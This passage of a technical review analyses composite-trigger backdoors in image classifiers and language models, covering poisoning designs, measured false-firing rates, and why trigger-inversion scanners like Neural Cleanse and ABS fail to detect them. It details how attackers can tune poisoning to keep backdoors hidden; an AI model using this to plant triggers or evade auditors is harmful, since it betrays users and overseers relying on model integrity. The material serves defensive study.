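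The same calculation gives a tighter limit for models with fewer labels. The last column below shows how often A and B would have to misfire to explain the whole drop in clean accuracy, if accuracy on every other class stayed the same:

| Classifier | Share of test images showing A or B | Drop in clean accuracy | Misfires on A and B that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.3 points | 1.5% |
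| Traffic signs | 4.7% | 0.5 points | 11% |
| Faces | 0.16% | less than 0.1 points | up to 64% |

These aren't strict upper limits, because accuracy gains on other classes could offset further misfires. For CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy is fairly good evidence that an airplane alone rarely produces the label "bird".

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues show sample photographs of A, B, C and other people, and remark that the backdoored model identifies them individually with 99.7% accuracy on average. This is the overall accuracy again, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about A and B in particular. Separate accuracy figures for A and B would have shown how often the model misidentifies either person alone, and would have required no new test images.

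Per-class accuracy on a test set of single portraits still can't reveal misfires on photographs of A with K. The model could output C for every photograph of A with K without losing any clean accuracy.

### Which cases the training images settle

Lin and colleagues' three kinds of training image give the network a correct answer for some incomplete triggers but not for others:

| Case | Training images that show it | Label |
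|---|---|---|
| A alone or B alone | normal images | A or B |
| A with A, or B with B | mixed samples | A or B |
| A with B | poisoned images | C |
| A with K, or B with K | none | – |
| K with a fourth class, L | none | – |

In each pass through the CIFAR-10 data, the network sees about 2,500 normal airplanes, 2,500 joined pairs of airplane halves (the mixed samples) and 5,000 airplanes joined to cars. Half of the images that contain an airplane therefore have the label "bird". The network can't fit these labels by reacting to the airplane alone, and the mixed samples stop it from labeling every joined picture with an airplane "bird", so it has to use the other half of the picture too.

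It does not have to recognise a car there. At least three rules fit all the training images equally well, and they differ only on combinations that the training set lacks:

| Test image | Rule 1: A and B give C | Rule 2: A and any other class give C | Rule 3: any two different classes give C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with K | A or K | C | C |
| B with K | B or K | B or K | C |
| K with L | K or L | K or L | C |

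Lin and colleagues' prediction frequencies for CIFAR-10 are evidence against the third rule, but they can't easily separate the first rule from the second because they average over everything joined to an airplane. The face-verification network leaves the same ambiguity because its training triplets contain no picture of A with a stranger.

The training data gives some reason to expect the first rule. Car features appear in every poisoned image, so training can raise the score for "bird" by linking it to those features. Frog features never appear with a false label, and every normal frog image trains the network to keep the score for "bird" low. Training therefore does not directly push the network to treat a frog beside an airplane as part of the trigger.

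This argument is weaker if K resembles B. In CIFAR-10, trucks share wheels, windows and a general shape with cars, so an airplane joined to a truck is a better test than an airplane joined to a frog. For a face recogniser, the equivalent test is A beside somebody who looks like B.

### The trade-off with missed triggers

The small scoring model from earlier shows why an attacker can't simply make the backdoor stricter. It gives A a score of $10a$ and adds $\max(0,\, 14(a+b)-12)$ to the score of C, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the features of A and B. Replace the 12 with a threshold $t$ of at most 14. For clearly visible faces, the two margins are

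$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A alone:} \quad & 10 - (14 - t) = t - 4 \\
\text{A and B:} \quad & (28 - t) - 10 = 18 - t
\end{aligned}
$$

The first margin, which protects against false firing, is the distance by which A beats C. The second is the distance by which C beats A when the trigger is complete. With $t = 12$, the margins are 8 and 6. They always sum to 14, the weight in the added term, so raising the threshold increases the first margin and reduces the second by the same amount.

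The effect is easier to see in more ambiguous images. In the table, K is clearly visible beside A and shares some features with B, so $b$ is above zero. The last column assumes A and B are equally visible and nobody else is in the picture.

| Threshold $t$ | Margin, A alone | Margin, A and B | A with K gives C if $b$ exceeds | A and B give C if both strengths exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
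| 12 | 8 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Suppose a lookalike has 60% of B's features. With a threshold of 12, A beside the lookalike gives C a score of 10.4, just above A's score of 10, so the backdoor fires falsely. A threshold of 14 prevents this, but the backdoor then fails to fire on a real pair if each object has a strength of only 0.7.

A larger weight would increase the sum of the margins but wouldn't solve this problem, because a lookalike with $b = 0.6$ and a half-hidden B with $b = 0.6$ produce the same added term whatever the weight and threshold are. Separating them requires features that distinguish the two people better.

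Under this model, two instances of A should also be less likely to cause false firing than A with a lookalike. Even if a second picture of A doubled $a$ to 2, A would still outscore C by 20 to 16. When a network fires on two pictures of one class, the cause is more likely to be a shortcut, such as the edge left by the mixer.

### Training with incomplete triggers

An attacker who controls training can add correctly labelled images that contain only part of the trigger, so that the model learns not to fire on them. The clearest measurements of how well this works come from models that process text, or text and images together. The triggers in those models are added words and patches rather than classes the model already recognises, so the measured rates don't apply directly to pairs of ordinary objects.

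Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, attacked models that answer a written question about a picture. The trigger was a patch in the centre of the picture together with the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the planted answer was "wallet". They divided the poisoned examples into three equal groups. One group had both parts of the trigger and the false answer, while the other two had only the patch or only the word and kept the correct answer. They then trained further models without the incomplete examples:

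| Patch | Incomplete examples in training | ASR, patch and word | Patch alone | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | yes | 78.5% | 0.05% | 22.7% |
| Plain colour | no | 100.0% | 0.00% | 100.0% |
| Optimised | yes | 98.3% | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| Optimised | no | 99.99% | 0.02% | 98.2% |

Each row is an average over eight models. Models trained without the incomplete examples had an almost perfect attack success rate (ASR), but they had learned to react to a single word. They also saw about three times as many complete triggers, but that difference is unlikely to explain the result. When Walmer and colleagues increased the amount of poisoning in models that did have incomplete examples, false firing on the word became less common.

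When the backdoor was built with the plain patch, the word alone still set it off on more than a fifth of the questions, even with incomplete examples. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to the fixed object detector that supplies the model's visual information. The detector can distort or lose a plain square, but the word always reaches the model intact. False firing on the word nearly disappeared when they used the optimised patch, which they designed to make the detector report a particular object there, such as purple flowers.

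How often the backdoor fires on one component alone therefore depends on how well the model detects the other. If the detector misses the patch, the model can't distinguish a complete trigger from the word alone. It must then fire on both or miss both, although the two have different labels in training. Pairs of ordinary objects could have the same problem if one is much smaller, such as the knife beside a cake or the mouse beside a keyboard in Lin and colleagues' detectors. For these pairs, it makes sense to test the larger object alone first.

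Walmer and colleagues also used small photographs of real objects as patches, and these often worked worse than plain-coloured patches. A composite trigger needs components that the model recognises well in the conditions where the attacker uses them.

Across a wider range of models, more capable ones tended to be better at distinguishing the full trigger from one component alone. With the same detector and optimised patches, the smallest model had an attack success rate of 88.0% and fired on the word alone 12.2% of the time. One of the largest had almost the same success rate, 88.6%, but fired on the word alone 7.2% of the time.

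These experiments also confirm that clean accuracy is a poor check for false firing. Models with plain patches fired on the word "consider" alone for almost 30% of questions on average, yet they lost almost no accuracy on clean data, where questions seldom begin with that word. Walmer and colleagues argue that a two-part trigger makes accidental discovery exponentially less likely. This holds only if the model needs both parts and the parts occur independently, but ordinary objects such as people and cars tend to appear together.

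### Cases that the extra examples miss

Huang and colleagues tested incomplete examples in more detail. Their backdoor was meant to work only with "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, so an incomplete example could also contain both words in the wrong places. The table shows their results for LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Examples with the complete trigger made up 10% of the training set for the backdoored versions.

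| Incomplete examples in training | ASR | "instantly" alone | "frankly" alone | Both in instruction | Both in message | Both, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.9% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| One word, in its proper place | 100.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 22.6% | 3.0% |
| One word, and both in wrong places | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| No backdoor | 16.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

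The model without a backdoor has an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.5% because that measure includes messages for which "joy" is the correct label. The false-firing rates exclude those messages.

In the first row, the model had in effect learned a one-word trigger. "Frankly" also produced "joy" 93.8% of the time when it appeared alone in the instruction, where no training example had put it, while "instantly" had almost no effect in any position. A and B need separate rates because the average of the two single-word rates, about 51%, describes neither word.

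The second row is the most relevant to composite triggers in images. Training on correctly labeled examples of each word alone lowered the single-word rates to the level of ordinary errors. But putting both words in the instruction, a case absent from the training data, still set off the backdoor 44.3% of the time. All the rates fell to the level of the clean model only after Huang and colleagues added examples with both words in the wrong places.

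Lin and colleagues' training data has a similar gap, since it covers A alone and B alone but not A with K. The comparison isn't exact, because the cases that misfired contained both words, whereas A with K lacks a component. Still, those misfires show that correct behaviour on single components isn't enough evidence of correct behaviour in other cases.

Huang and colleagues also attacked models that take an image and text, with a red patch and the word "perhaps" as the trigger. Both models were trained with examples of the patch alone and the word alone. The patch alone almost never set off the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone did so more than 60% of the time. Walmer and colleagues had a similar result, and both groups suggest that the word gives the model a stronger signal than a meaningless red patch.

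*MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a short marker at the start of a text with a minimum length. The training set covers all four combinations of the two conditions, and only text that meets both gets the malicious output. Because the marker can dominate the weaker length signal, the attack also uses a sampling method that accounts for the boundary between short and long texts. For an umbrella trigger, ordinary photographs already show many arrangements that should not activate it, but the attack could need similar extra examples near the limits of its spatial rule.

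### The number of examples needed

A trigger with $n$ components has $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations, which contain at least one component but not all of them. There are 2 for a pair, 6 for three components and 14 for four. In Lin and colleagues' four-person backdoor, normal portraits cover only 4 of the 14.

Huang and colleagues needed five kinds of incomplete example for two trigger words, because the position of each word mattered. By default, they used as many examples of each kind as examples with the complete trigger. Their headline result for LLaMA-7B used 3% poisoning, so the incomplete examples amounted to another 15% of the original training set. These examples have correct answers, so an owner who checked the labels would find nothing wrong with them, but might notice that two ordinary words were unusually common.

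Using fewer incomplete examples can increase false firing. For GPT-J-6B, another language model, the false-firing rate for "instantly" alone was 35.1% when the training data contained half as many of each kind of incomplete example as complete triggers, and 3.4% when the numbers were equal. Complete triggers made up 3% of the training data in both cases. Huang and colleagues found that adding incomplete examples could slightly lower the ASR, which is consistent with the scoring model, and that further increases eventually brought no clear benefit.

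False firing also depends on the amount of poisoning. With complete triggers in 1% of the data, LLaMA-30B, the largest model they tested, had an ASR of 50.8% but gave the planted answer to 39.4% of messages with "frankly" alone. At 3%, the ASR was 96.5% and "frankly" alone no longer had a noticeable effect. At 5%, false firing was below 1% in every case, but the ASR fell to 50.3%. The ASR then rose to 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes learns too much from the incomplete examples and treats the words as a reason not to fire. They repeated the evaluation three times but do not mention repeating the training, so the drop at 5% could also be specific to one training run.

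In the multi-label attack, the examples with only part of the trigger come from the unedited photographs. Chen and colleagues state that the model predicts normally whenever a trigger category is missing, but their evidence is good overall performance on clean images, which does not isolate the photographs containing only part of the trigger. For the trigger {person, car, traffic light}, a useful test would measure how often the backdoored model misses the traffic light in photographs with at most one of the other two objects, and compare that with the clean model's rate on the same photographs.

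### Rates to report

Measuring these rates requires knowing the trigger, so they are most useful to researchers who publish an attack and auditors who already suspect a particular combination. The tests should include images made without the training mixer, and all the images should also be run through a clean model of the same design.

Testing more images puts a tighter upper limit on the true rate of false firing. If none of 100 independent images gives the planted output, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 300 does, the limit is about 1%. For A with K, the choice of partners also matters, because a hundred photographs of A with the same stranger could miss a lookalike who sets off the backdoor every time.

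| Rate | Test images | Likely meaning of a rate well above the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| A alone and B alone, separately | Photographs with one component | One component is enough |
| A with K and B with K, separately | Each component with many randomly chosen partners | The other component can be almost anything |
| A or B with a lookalike | One component beside a class or person similar to the missing one | The model confuses the lookalike with the missing component |
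| A with A and B with B | Two different pictures of the same component | The model reacts to a repeated component or a joining edge |
| K with L | Two different classes, neither of them a component | Any mixed pair, or the joining edge, is enough |
| Each incomplete group | For three or more components, every group with at least one missing | Part of the group is enough |
| Wrong relation | All components present, with one spatial condition broken at a time and borderline cases counted separately | The model ignores that condition or applies it loosely |
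| Full trigger | All components in the required arrangement | The backdoor works as intended; this is the ASR |
| Full trigger in ordinary use | Unedited images from the model's normal source | Chance combinations set off the backdoor; this is correct firing, not false firing |

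## Why trigger inversion misses a combination

Measuring false firing requires a suspected trigger. Without one, an auditor can try trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that pushes the model towards a given label. In 2020, Lin and colleagues ran two such tools, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), on models backdoored with their composite triggers, and neither detected a backdoor.

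### How Neural Cleanse searches

For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to images of all other classes. A pattern $\delta$ holds the patch's colours, and a mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamped version of an image $x$ as

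$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a label $y$, the search adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \text{CE}(f(x'),\, y) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model $f$ gives $y$ a high probability. The second is a size penalty. $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target.

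Researchers still use the method as a check. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) takes up to 300 steps per label, stops early once the model's average confidence in the label reaches 99%, and adds a small penalty for ragged masks.

After one search per label, Neural Cleanse compares the masks. A planted patch should give its target label a much smaller mask than the others. The anomaly index measures how unusual the smallest one is:

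$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\left|\,\text{smallest mask} - \text{median mask}\,\right|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.

Suppose that nine of ten labels have masks of 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 pixels. A tenth mask of 20 pixels would have an index of 4.2, and one of 75 pixels would have an index of 1.2. The tenth mask would need to be smaller than about 60 pixels for its index to exceed the usual threshold of 2.

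*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an index above 2 as showing a backdoor with 95% confidence. That figure is the share of a normal distribution that lies within two standard deviations, and it applies to one label at a time rather than to the whole model. If mask sizes were normal and independent, a clean model would have at least one suspiciously small mask about 20% of the time with ten labels and more than 60% of the time with 43.

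### How ABS searches

ABS amplifies single neurons to find those that push the output towards one label, as in the scans of the CIFAR-10 models described earlier. It then searches for a small input pattern that activates such a neuron. Searching only for these suspicious neurons avoids a full search for every label. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, chose ABS over Neural Cleanse for most of their experiments because ABS is much faster, taking 337 seconds per model on average.

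### The scans of 2020

Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on each model and averaged the results, because the method starts from random values. They gave it the full validation set, and they gave ABS five images per label.

| Scan | Clean model | Backdoored model | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | 1.37 | 1.26 | above 2 |
| Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | 1.57 | 1.60 | above 2 |
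| Neural Cleanse, faces | no result after four days | no result after four days | above 2 |
| ABS pixel pattern, CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 0.22 | often above 0.9 |
| ABS filter, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | often above 0.9 |

The backdoored model has the lower anomaly index on CIFAR-10 but the higher one on traffic signs, so the small differences look like noise. If ABS computed its success rates on the 50 images it received, the difference between 0.22 and 0.24 is one image. The CIFAR-10 models in which Lin and colleagues retrained only some layers scored between 0.24 and 0.36, also far below the scores of typical patch backdoors.

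A low anomaly index alone doesn't prove much, because Neural Cleanse also misses some of the patch backdoors it is designed to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that this can happen when the search gets stuck in a poor solution. Lin and colleagues give better evidence by comparing mask sizes during the search. For a model with a patch backdoor, the smallest mask quickly shrank to an exceptionally small size. For a clean model and a model with a composite backdoor, the smallest masks stayed larger and similar in size to each other throughout. Ten other models they inspected behaved the same way.

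The paper's abstract says that neither scanner can detect any of the injected backdoors, but these tests don't support a claim that broad. The face scan produced no answer. The paper tests ABS only on CIFAR-10, because the released program worked only on that dataset, and it tests neither scanner on the object detectors.

### The assumptions behind the search

Both tools rely on the trigger being small. Patches usually are, but when a CIFAR-10 picture joins half an airplane to half a car, the trigger fills the whole picture. Even in the larger face photographs, the trigger consists of two whole faces. An attacker doesn't need to make it smaller, since two people in a photograph look normal at any size.

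Neural Cleanse also assumes that one fixed pattern works on every image. A composite trigger has no fixed appearance, because any picture of A with any picture of B should work. But one well-chosen picture of A and B might still work on most photographs if the search allowed a pattern that large, since Lin and colleagues' face backdoor worked on 81.7% of photographs that also showed a third person. The size penalty is therefore a bigger obstacle than the variety of possible triggers.

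ABS assumes that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger and that ordinary features barely activate them. Lin and colleagues measured the largest increase in activation in each hidden layer when the trigger was present. A patch caused a far larger increase than a composite trigger, which reuses existing features and caused no obvious increase.

A single neuron can still carry the backdoor. In the scoring model from earlier sections, one thresholding unit adds to the score of C when A and B are both present. If ABS raised that unit's activation, the output would change to C, so ABS would flag the unit as a suspect. Finding a pattern that activates the unit would be harder, because the pattern has to contain enough of A and B, and ABS limits its size.

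The last assumption is that the scan finishes in reasonable time. Neural Cleanse timed out after four days on the backdoored face recogniser, which took only 13.2 hours to train. To finish within four days, it would have had to average less than about four and a half minutes on each of the 1,283 people. The tool would have been just as slow on a face recogniser with a patch backdoor, so the timeout is not evidence that composite triggers are hard to find. The searches for different labels are also independent, so a defender with more computers could run them in parallel.

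### What the search finds instead

The scoring model also shows why a search that does finish returns a normal-looking answer. It gives A, B and C scores of $10a$, $10b$ and $10c$, and adds $\max(0,\,14(a+b)-12)$ to the score of C. Suppose the search starts from a clear photograph of another person, K, who scores 10, and the size penalty is the same for each unit of feature strength. The table gives the strength at which the score of C equals the highest other score. For comparison, the first row shows a separate patch backdoor that adds $100p$ to the score of C, where $p$ is the strength of the patch.

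| What the search adds to the photograph of K | Strength needed |
|---|---|
| The planted patch | 0.1 |
| C's own features | 1 |
| A and B together | 1.57 in total |
| A alone | 3 |

The patch needs a mask one-tenth the size of the one needed to add C's own features, so C's mask is unusually small. With the composite backdoor, adding C's own features takes the smallest mask, as in a clean model. The search therefore produces something that resembles C, the mask has a normal size, and the anomaly index stays low.

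Choosing other numbers for the backdoor doesn't change this result. Let the added term be $\max(0,\,w(a+b)-t)$, with a weight $w$ and a threshold $t$. For A alone to keep its correct label, C's score of $w-t$ must be below 10. For A and B to beat K, their total strength must exceed $(10+t)/w$. The two conditions are linked:

$$w - t < 10 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{10+t}{w} > 1$$

In this model, a composite backdoor that does not fire on a single component alone therefore always has a higher search cost than C's own features. If the backdoor does fire on one component alone, the cost drops below 1, and inversion is more likely to find it. Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model trained without mixed samples is an extreme case, since ABS found the edge that had become its real trigger.

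The search also has nothing to guide it toward the pair. Optimisation follows small improvements, but the added term stays at zero until $a+b$ passes 0.86. Below that, adding a little of A or B raises a competing class's score without raising C's.

The inequality is only a guide, because real features don't all take up the same number of pixels. A car's wheels might need fewer than a convincing bird. But *Pick your Poison* supports the general prediction. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane.

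### Starting from one of the components

The result changes if the search starts from photographs of A instead of K. A is already present at full strength, so C's score matches A's once $b$ reaches 0.57. Using C's own features instead would take a strength of 0.8, or 1 in a clean model. The added term is also above zero from the start, so each small addition of B raises C's score and gives the search a direction to follow.

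A defender could exploit this by searching for a pattern that changes one particular class into another, rather than a pattern that works on all classes. But this takes one search for each ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for ten labels, 1,806 for 43 labels, and more than 1.6 million for the face recogniser. The signal is also weaker than for a patch. In the earlier list of ten masks, one with 57% of the median size would have an anomaly index of about 2.3, just above the threshold.

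Liu and colleagues may have found an example of this when they reconstructed a trigger from a CIFAR-10 model that labels images containing both an airplane and a car as "bird". The reconstructed pattern had features of a car, such as wheels. The scoring model predicts this for a search that starts from airplanes, but they don't say which class their search started from.

### An untested claim about multi-label classifiers

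Chen and colleagues list inversion among seven defences that their label-only attack bypasses, but they did not test the attack against it. They argue instead that inversion methods cannot be applied because the attack adds no trigger to the input images.

Trigger inversion doesn't use the poisoned training images, so the lack of an added pattern in them is a weak reason to expect it to fail. It searches for a change to an input that alters the model's output, and adding a person to a photograph of a car should make the backdoored model stop reporting the car. The paper's experiment with a television pasted beside a car depends on such a change.

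Neural Cleanse would need to be adapted, because it searches for a pattern that makes a label appear, while most of Chen and colleagues' backdoors remove one. The modified search would start from photographs of a car and look for a pattern that removes the "car" label without covering the vehicle. In a clean model, a person beside the car shouldn't have this effect, so a person-shaped result would be a useful warning. For the trigger of a person, a car and a traffic light, the search would have to produce both the person and the traffic light, unless the photographs already contained one. Whether this would work in practice is unknown, but the case for trying it is stronger than Chen and colleagues suggest.

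### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Letting the search use more pixels so that it can find large triggers also makes it produce triggers for clean models. Liu and colleagues call these natural triggers, because they usually consist of strong features of the target class. For example, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels with the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made one clean model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as "junco".

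They measured the effect of the size limit on models from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which ran a detection competition. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. A lower limit would have missed some of the backdoored models' patches, which had between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the same clean models. These models classify synthetic signs, some of which differ only in a small central symbol, so small changes between classes are unusually easy to find.

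Tao and colleagues searched more widely for natural triggers, in 56 ordinary models they downloaded. One search found a patch covering 0.9% of an image that made a clean model misclassify 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. This contradicts the assumption that only an attacker can create a small, effective trigger. They counted 315 natural backdoors in total. In the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 and ABS found 53, all of them patches.

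Tao and colleagues also searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for what they call natural composite backdoors. The search replaced half of every picture with one optimised pattern, and the best patterns had an average success rate of 99.95%. The researchers say this is unsurprising, because replacing half an image with material from another class is very likely to change the model's answer.

These half-image patterns are not composite triggers in the sense used here, because they work with whatever is in the other half and don't need a particular second component. The model may be classifying the object in the larger or clearer half. The 99.95% figure therefore doesn't show that clean models have hidden rules such as "airplane and car give bird". Lin and colleagues found that their clean models very rarely gave the target label on pictures of the two components. Testing every pair of classes in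 clean models for an unexpected third label would be more informative.

Tao and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a model with a planted composite backdoor and again reached a very high success rate, with a pattern that didn't look much like the trigger. A defender learns almost nothing from a success rate near 100% for a half-image pattern, because clean models give the same result.

Retraining didn't remove the weakness either. Tao and colleagues hardened a clean model by training it on the patches their search produced, with correct labels. The success rate of new patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, but that of half-image patterns stayed at 100%, as it did when they hardened the model against changes of style, such as photographic filters. They suggest that mixing two images may not rely on the low-level features that hardening removes. Perhaps no training could remove this effect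 completely, because a picture that is half bird contains real evidence for the label "bird".

### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

EX-RAY, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets a scanner reconstruct large triggers instead of setting a strict size limit. It then checks whether each trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. A pattern that changes the model's answer from hummingbird to junco by adding a junco's beak is probably natural, but if adding wheels makes the model classify a picture as "bird", that suggests a backdoor.

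The check works on the activations of one layer deep in the network. Let V be the class of the original images and T the class that the trigger produces. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values separate V from T. Exchanging those values between an image of V and an image of T must make the model exchange its answers too. This gives a list $M_1$ with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. Repeating the procedure with images of V and the same images with the reconstructed trigger gives a second list, $M_2$. The trigger counts as natural if the lists overlap enough:

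$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Because the optimisation is imprecise, EX-RAY also classifies a trigger as natural if the two lists are interchangeable, meaning that exchanging the neurons in $M_1$ also reverses the effect of the trigger, and vice versa.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and five with composite backdoors made using Lin and colleagues' published code. They let ABS use 600 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture.

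| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS with the larger limit | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| ABS followed by EX-RAY | 5 of 5 | 4 of 20 |

ABS alone flagged everything at this setting, so the useful information came from comparing the features. This result is the clearest evidence that inversion can help find a composite trigger, but it comes from very few models. Five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 57%, and four false alarms out of 20 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 8% and 42%. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 20% would produce about 20 false alarms for every real detection.

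The evidence isn't independent, because Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang co-wrote the papers on the composite attack, ABS, EX-RAY and natural backdoors. They know these tools well, but another group might not get the same results.

EX-RAY can also dismiss a real backdoor when the trigger resembles the normal difference between two classes. In one TrojAI model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in border color, which was red or white. The same problem could affect a composite trigger whose target looks like one of its components. For example, wheels that would be suspicious in a trigger for "bird" would look natural in a trigger for "truck".

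Liu and colleagues also designed a patch backdoor to defeat the check by training the network to represent images with the trigger much like ordinary images of the target class. At a high setting, EX-RAY still flagged the backdoored model, but it also flagged 65% of clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy from 89% to 82%. Lin and colleagues' training loss similarly pulls pictures of A and B towards C, so the same problem is a realistic concern for composite triggers.

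### Searching in feature space

Another option is to search among the network's features instead of among pixels. A photographic filter changes every pixel, so it is a large change when measured by pixel count, but it may be a small change in the features that describe style. ABS's search for filters scored 0 on Lin and colleagues' composite backdoor. Tao and colleagues' more general method converts an image into features, changes them within a limit, and converts the result back into an image. They use this method to search for filters and styles, but they search for composite triggers in pixels.

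Changing the search space doesn't solve the problem in the scoring model, because that model already measures trigger size in features. C's own features need a strength of 1, and the pair needs more. *Pick your Poison* suggests distinguishing natural features from a planted trigger by comparing the reconstructed trigger's effect before and after repairing the model. A bird's own features should still suggest "bird" after the repair, while a planted association should weaken. But this test would also miss a composite trigger if the search had reconstructed only a bird.

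## Detecting a backdoor that depends on a combination

The model already has labels for the components of a composite trigger, so a defender can collect pictures of every possible component, combine them in pairs and look for a pair that the model gives an unrelated third label. Lin and colleagues proposed such a test, which doesn't require reconstructing a trigger.

### Joining pairs of classes

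The test measures what Lin and colleagues call the global prediction frequency. The defender repeatedly draws two test images of any class, joins them with a mixer and records the model's prediction. For each class, the results show how often the model predicts each label when that class fills half of the picture.

In the CIFAR-10 model that labels an airplane and a car together as "bird", the most common label for pictures with half an airplane was "airplane", followed by "bird". Pictures with half a car also led to "bird". The defender infers that the two classes together produce "bird" and calculates a score, called the rule intensity, from how much these frequencies stand out. If the score is high, the defender classifies the model as backdoored.

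Lin and colleagues tried the test on four clean and six backdoored CIFAR-10 models and found a threshold that separated the two groups. With the full validation set, they also detected every backdoored model from their experiments on training data and retraining, including one with a weak backdoor whose attack success rate (ASR) was only 22.5%.

However, they chose the threshold after seeing the scores, and the samples are small. Six detections out of six are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, and no false alarms on four clean models with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

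The frequencies are easy to misread as evidence of false firing. Suppose that the partner of each airplane comes equally often from all ten classes, that the backdoor fires on 80.8% of airplane-and-car pictures and on nothing else, and that the model otherwise picks either half equally often. The answers would then be:

| Partner of the airplane | Share of pictures | Answered "airplane" | Answered "bird" |
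|---|---|---|---|
| Another airplane | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Bird | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Car | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| One of the seven other classes | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| All partners | 100% | 51% | 13% |

Even if the backdoor never fired falsely, "bird" would come second with 13%, while a class such as "frog" would get 5%, because the true pair alone adds 8 points to "bird". Only a share above 13% would be a sign of false firing.

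The order of the answers still loosely limits how often the backdoor fires falsely. Under the same assumptions, "airplane" stays ahead of "bird" unless the backdoor fires on more than about 36% of the pictures that combine an airplane with one of the seven other classes. This is evidence against the rule that an airplane with anything else gives "bird", but the backdoor could still fire falsely on many of these pictures.

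Keeping a separate count for each pair would solve this problem. The count for the airplane and car would show "bird" about 81% of the time, and the counts for an airplane with a frog or a truck would show the false-firing rate directly. Separate counts matter more as the number of labels grows. Averaged over all partners, the true pair would add about 2 percentage points to the target's frequency with 43 traffic signs and only 0.07 points with 1,283 faces.

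### The mixer and the size of the search

The test gave high scores when the defender used the same kind of mixer as the attacker, but low scores when the defender's mixer cut the pictures diagonally. A network that had fully learned "airplane and car" should react to both layouts, so the CIFAR-10 backdoor seems to depend partly on how its training pictures were joined. However, a diagonal cut may also remove parts the network needs to recognise the objects.

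Lin and colleagues say that knowing the mixer matters most for low-resolution or complex datasets. Faces may be easier, since the researchers' face backdoor also worked on most of the few pictures they combined by hand. A defender who doesn't know the mixer can try several, but must repeat the search for each one.

That search covers only pairs, and larger groups quickly become too numerous:

| Model | Labels | Pairs | Groups of three |
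|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 903 | 12,341 |
| COCO | 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 822,403 | about 351 million |

Lin and colleagues could not complete the test on the face recogniser, which would have taken more than 11 hours. For pairs, more computing time would overcome this limit. Ten joined pictures for each pair make 8.2 million pictures, which a computer classifying 208 a second would finish in 11 hours. At the same speed, ten pictures for each group of three would take more than six months.

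The owner of a face recogniser may be able to avoid the search altogether by cropping every face and classifying each crop separately, so that the network never receives A and B in the same input. This doesn't help a model that must interpret a whole scene.

### Unusual combinations of activations

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* introduces Beatrix, a method that checks individual images as the model classifies them. It compares each image's activations inside the network with those of clean images that have the same label. When the model labels an image of an airplane and a car as "bird", the activations may still represent wheels and wings in a combination that pictures of birds don't produce.

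One layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to some feature at every position in the image. Let $v$ be a table of these activations with a row for each channel and a column for each position. Beatrix calculates the Gram matrix

$$G = v\,v^{\top}$$

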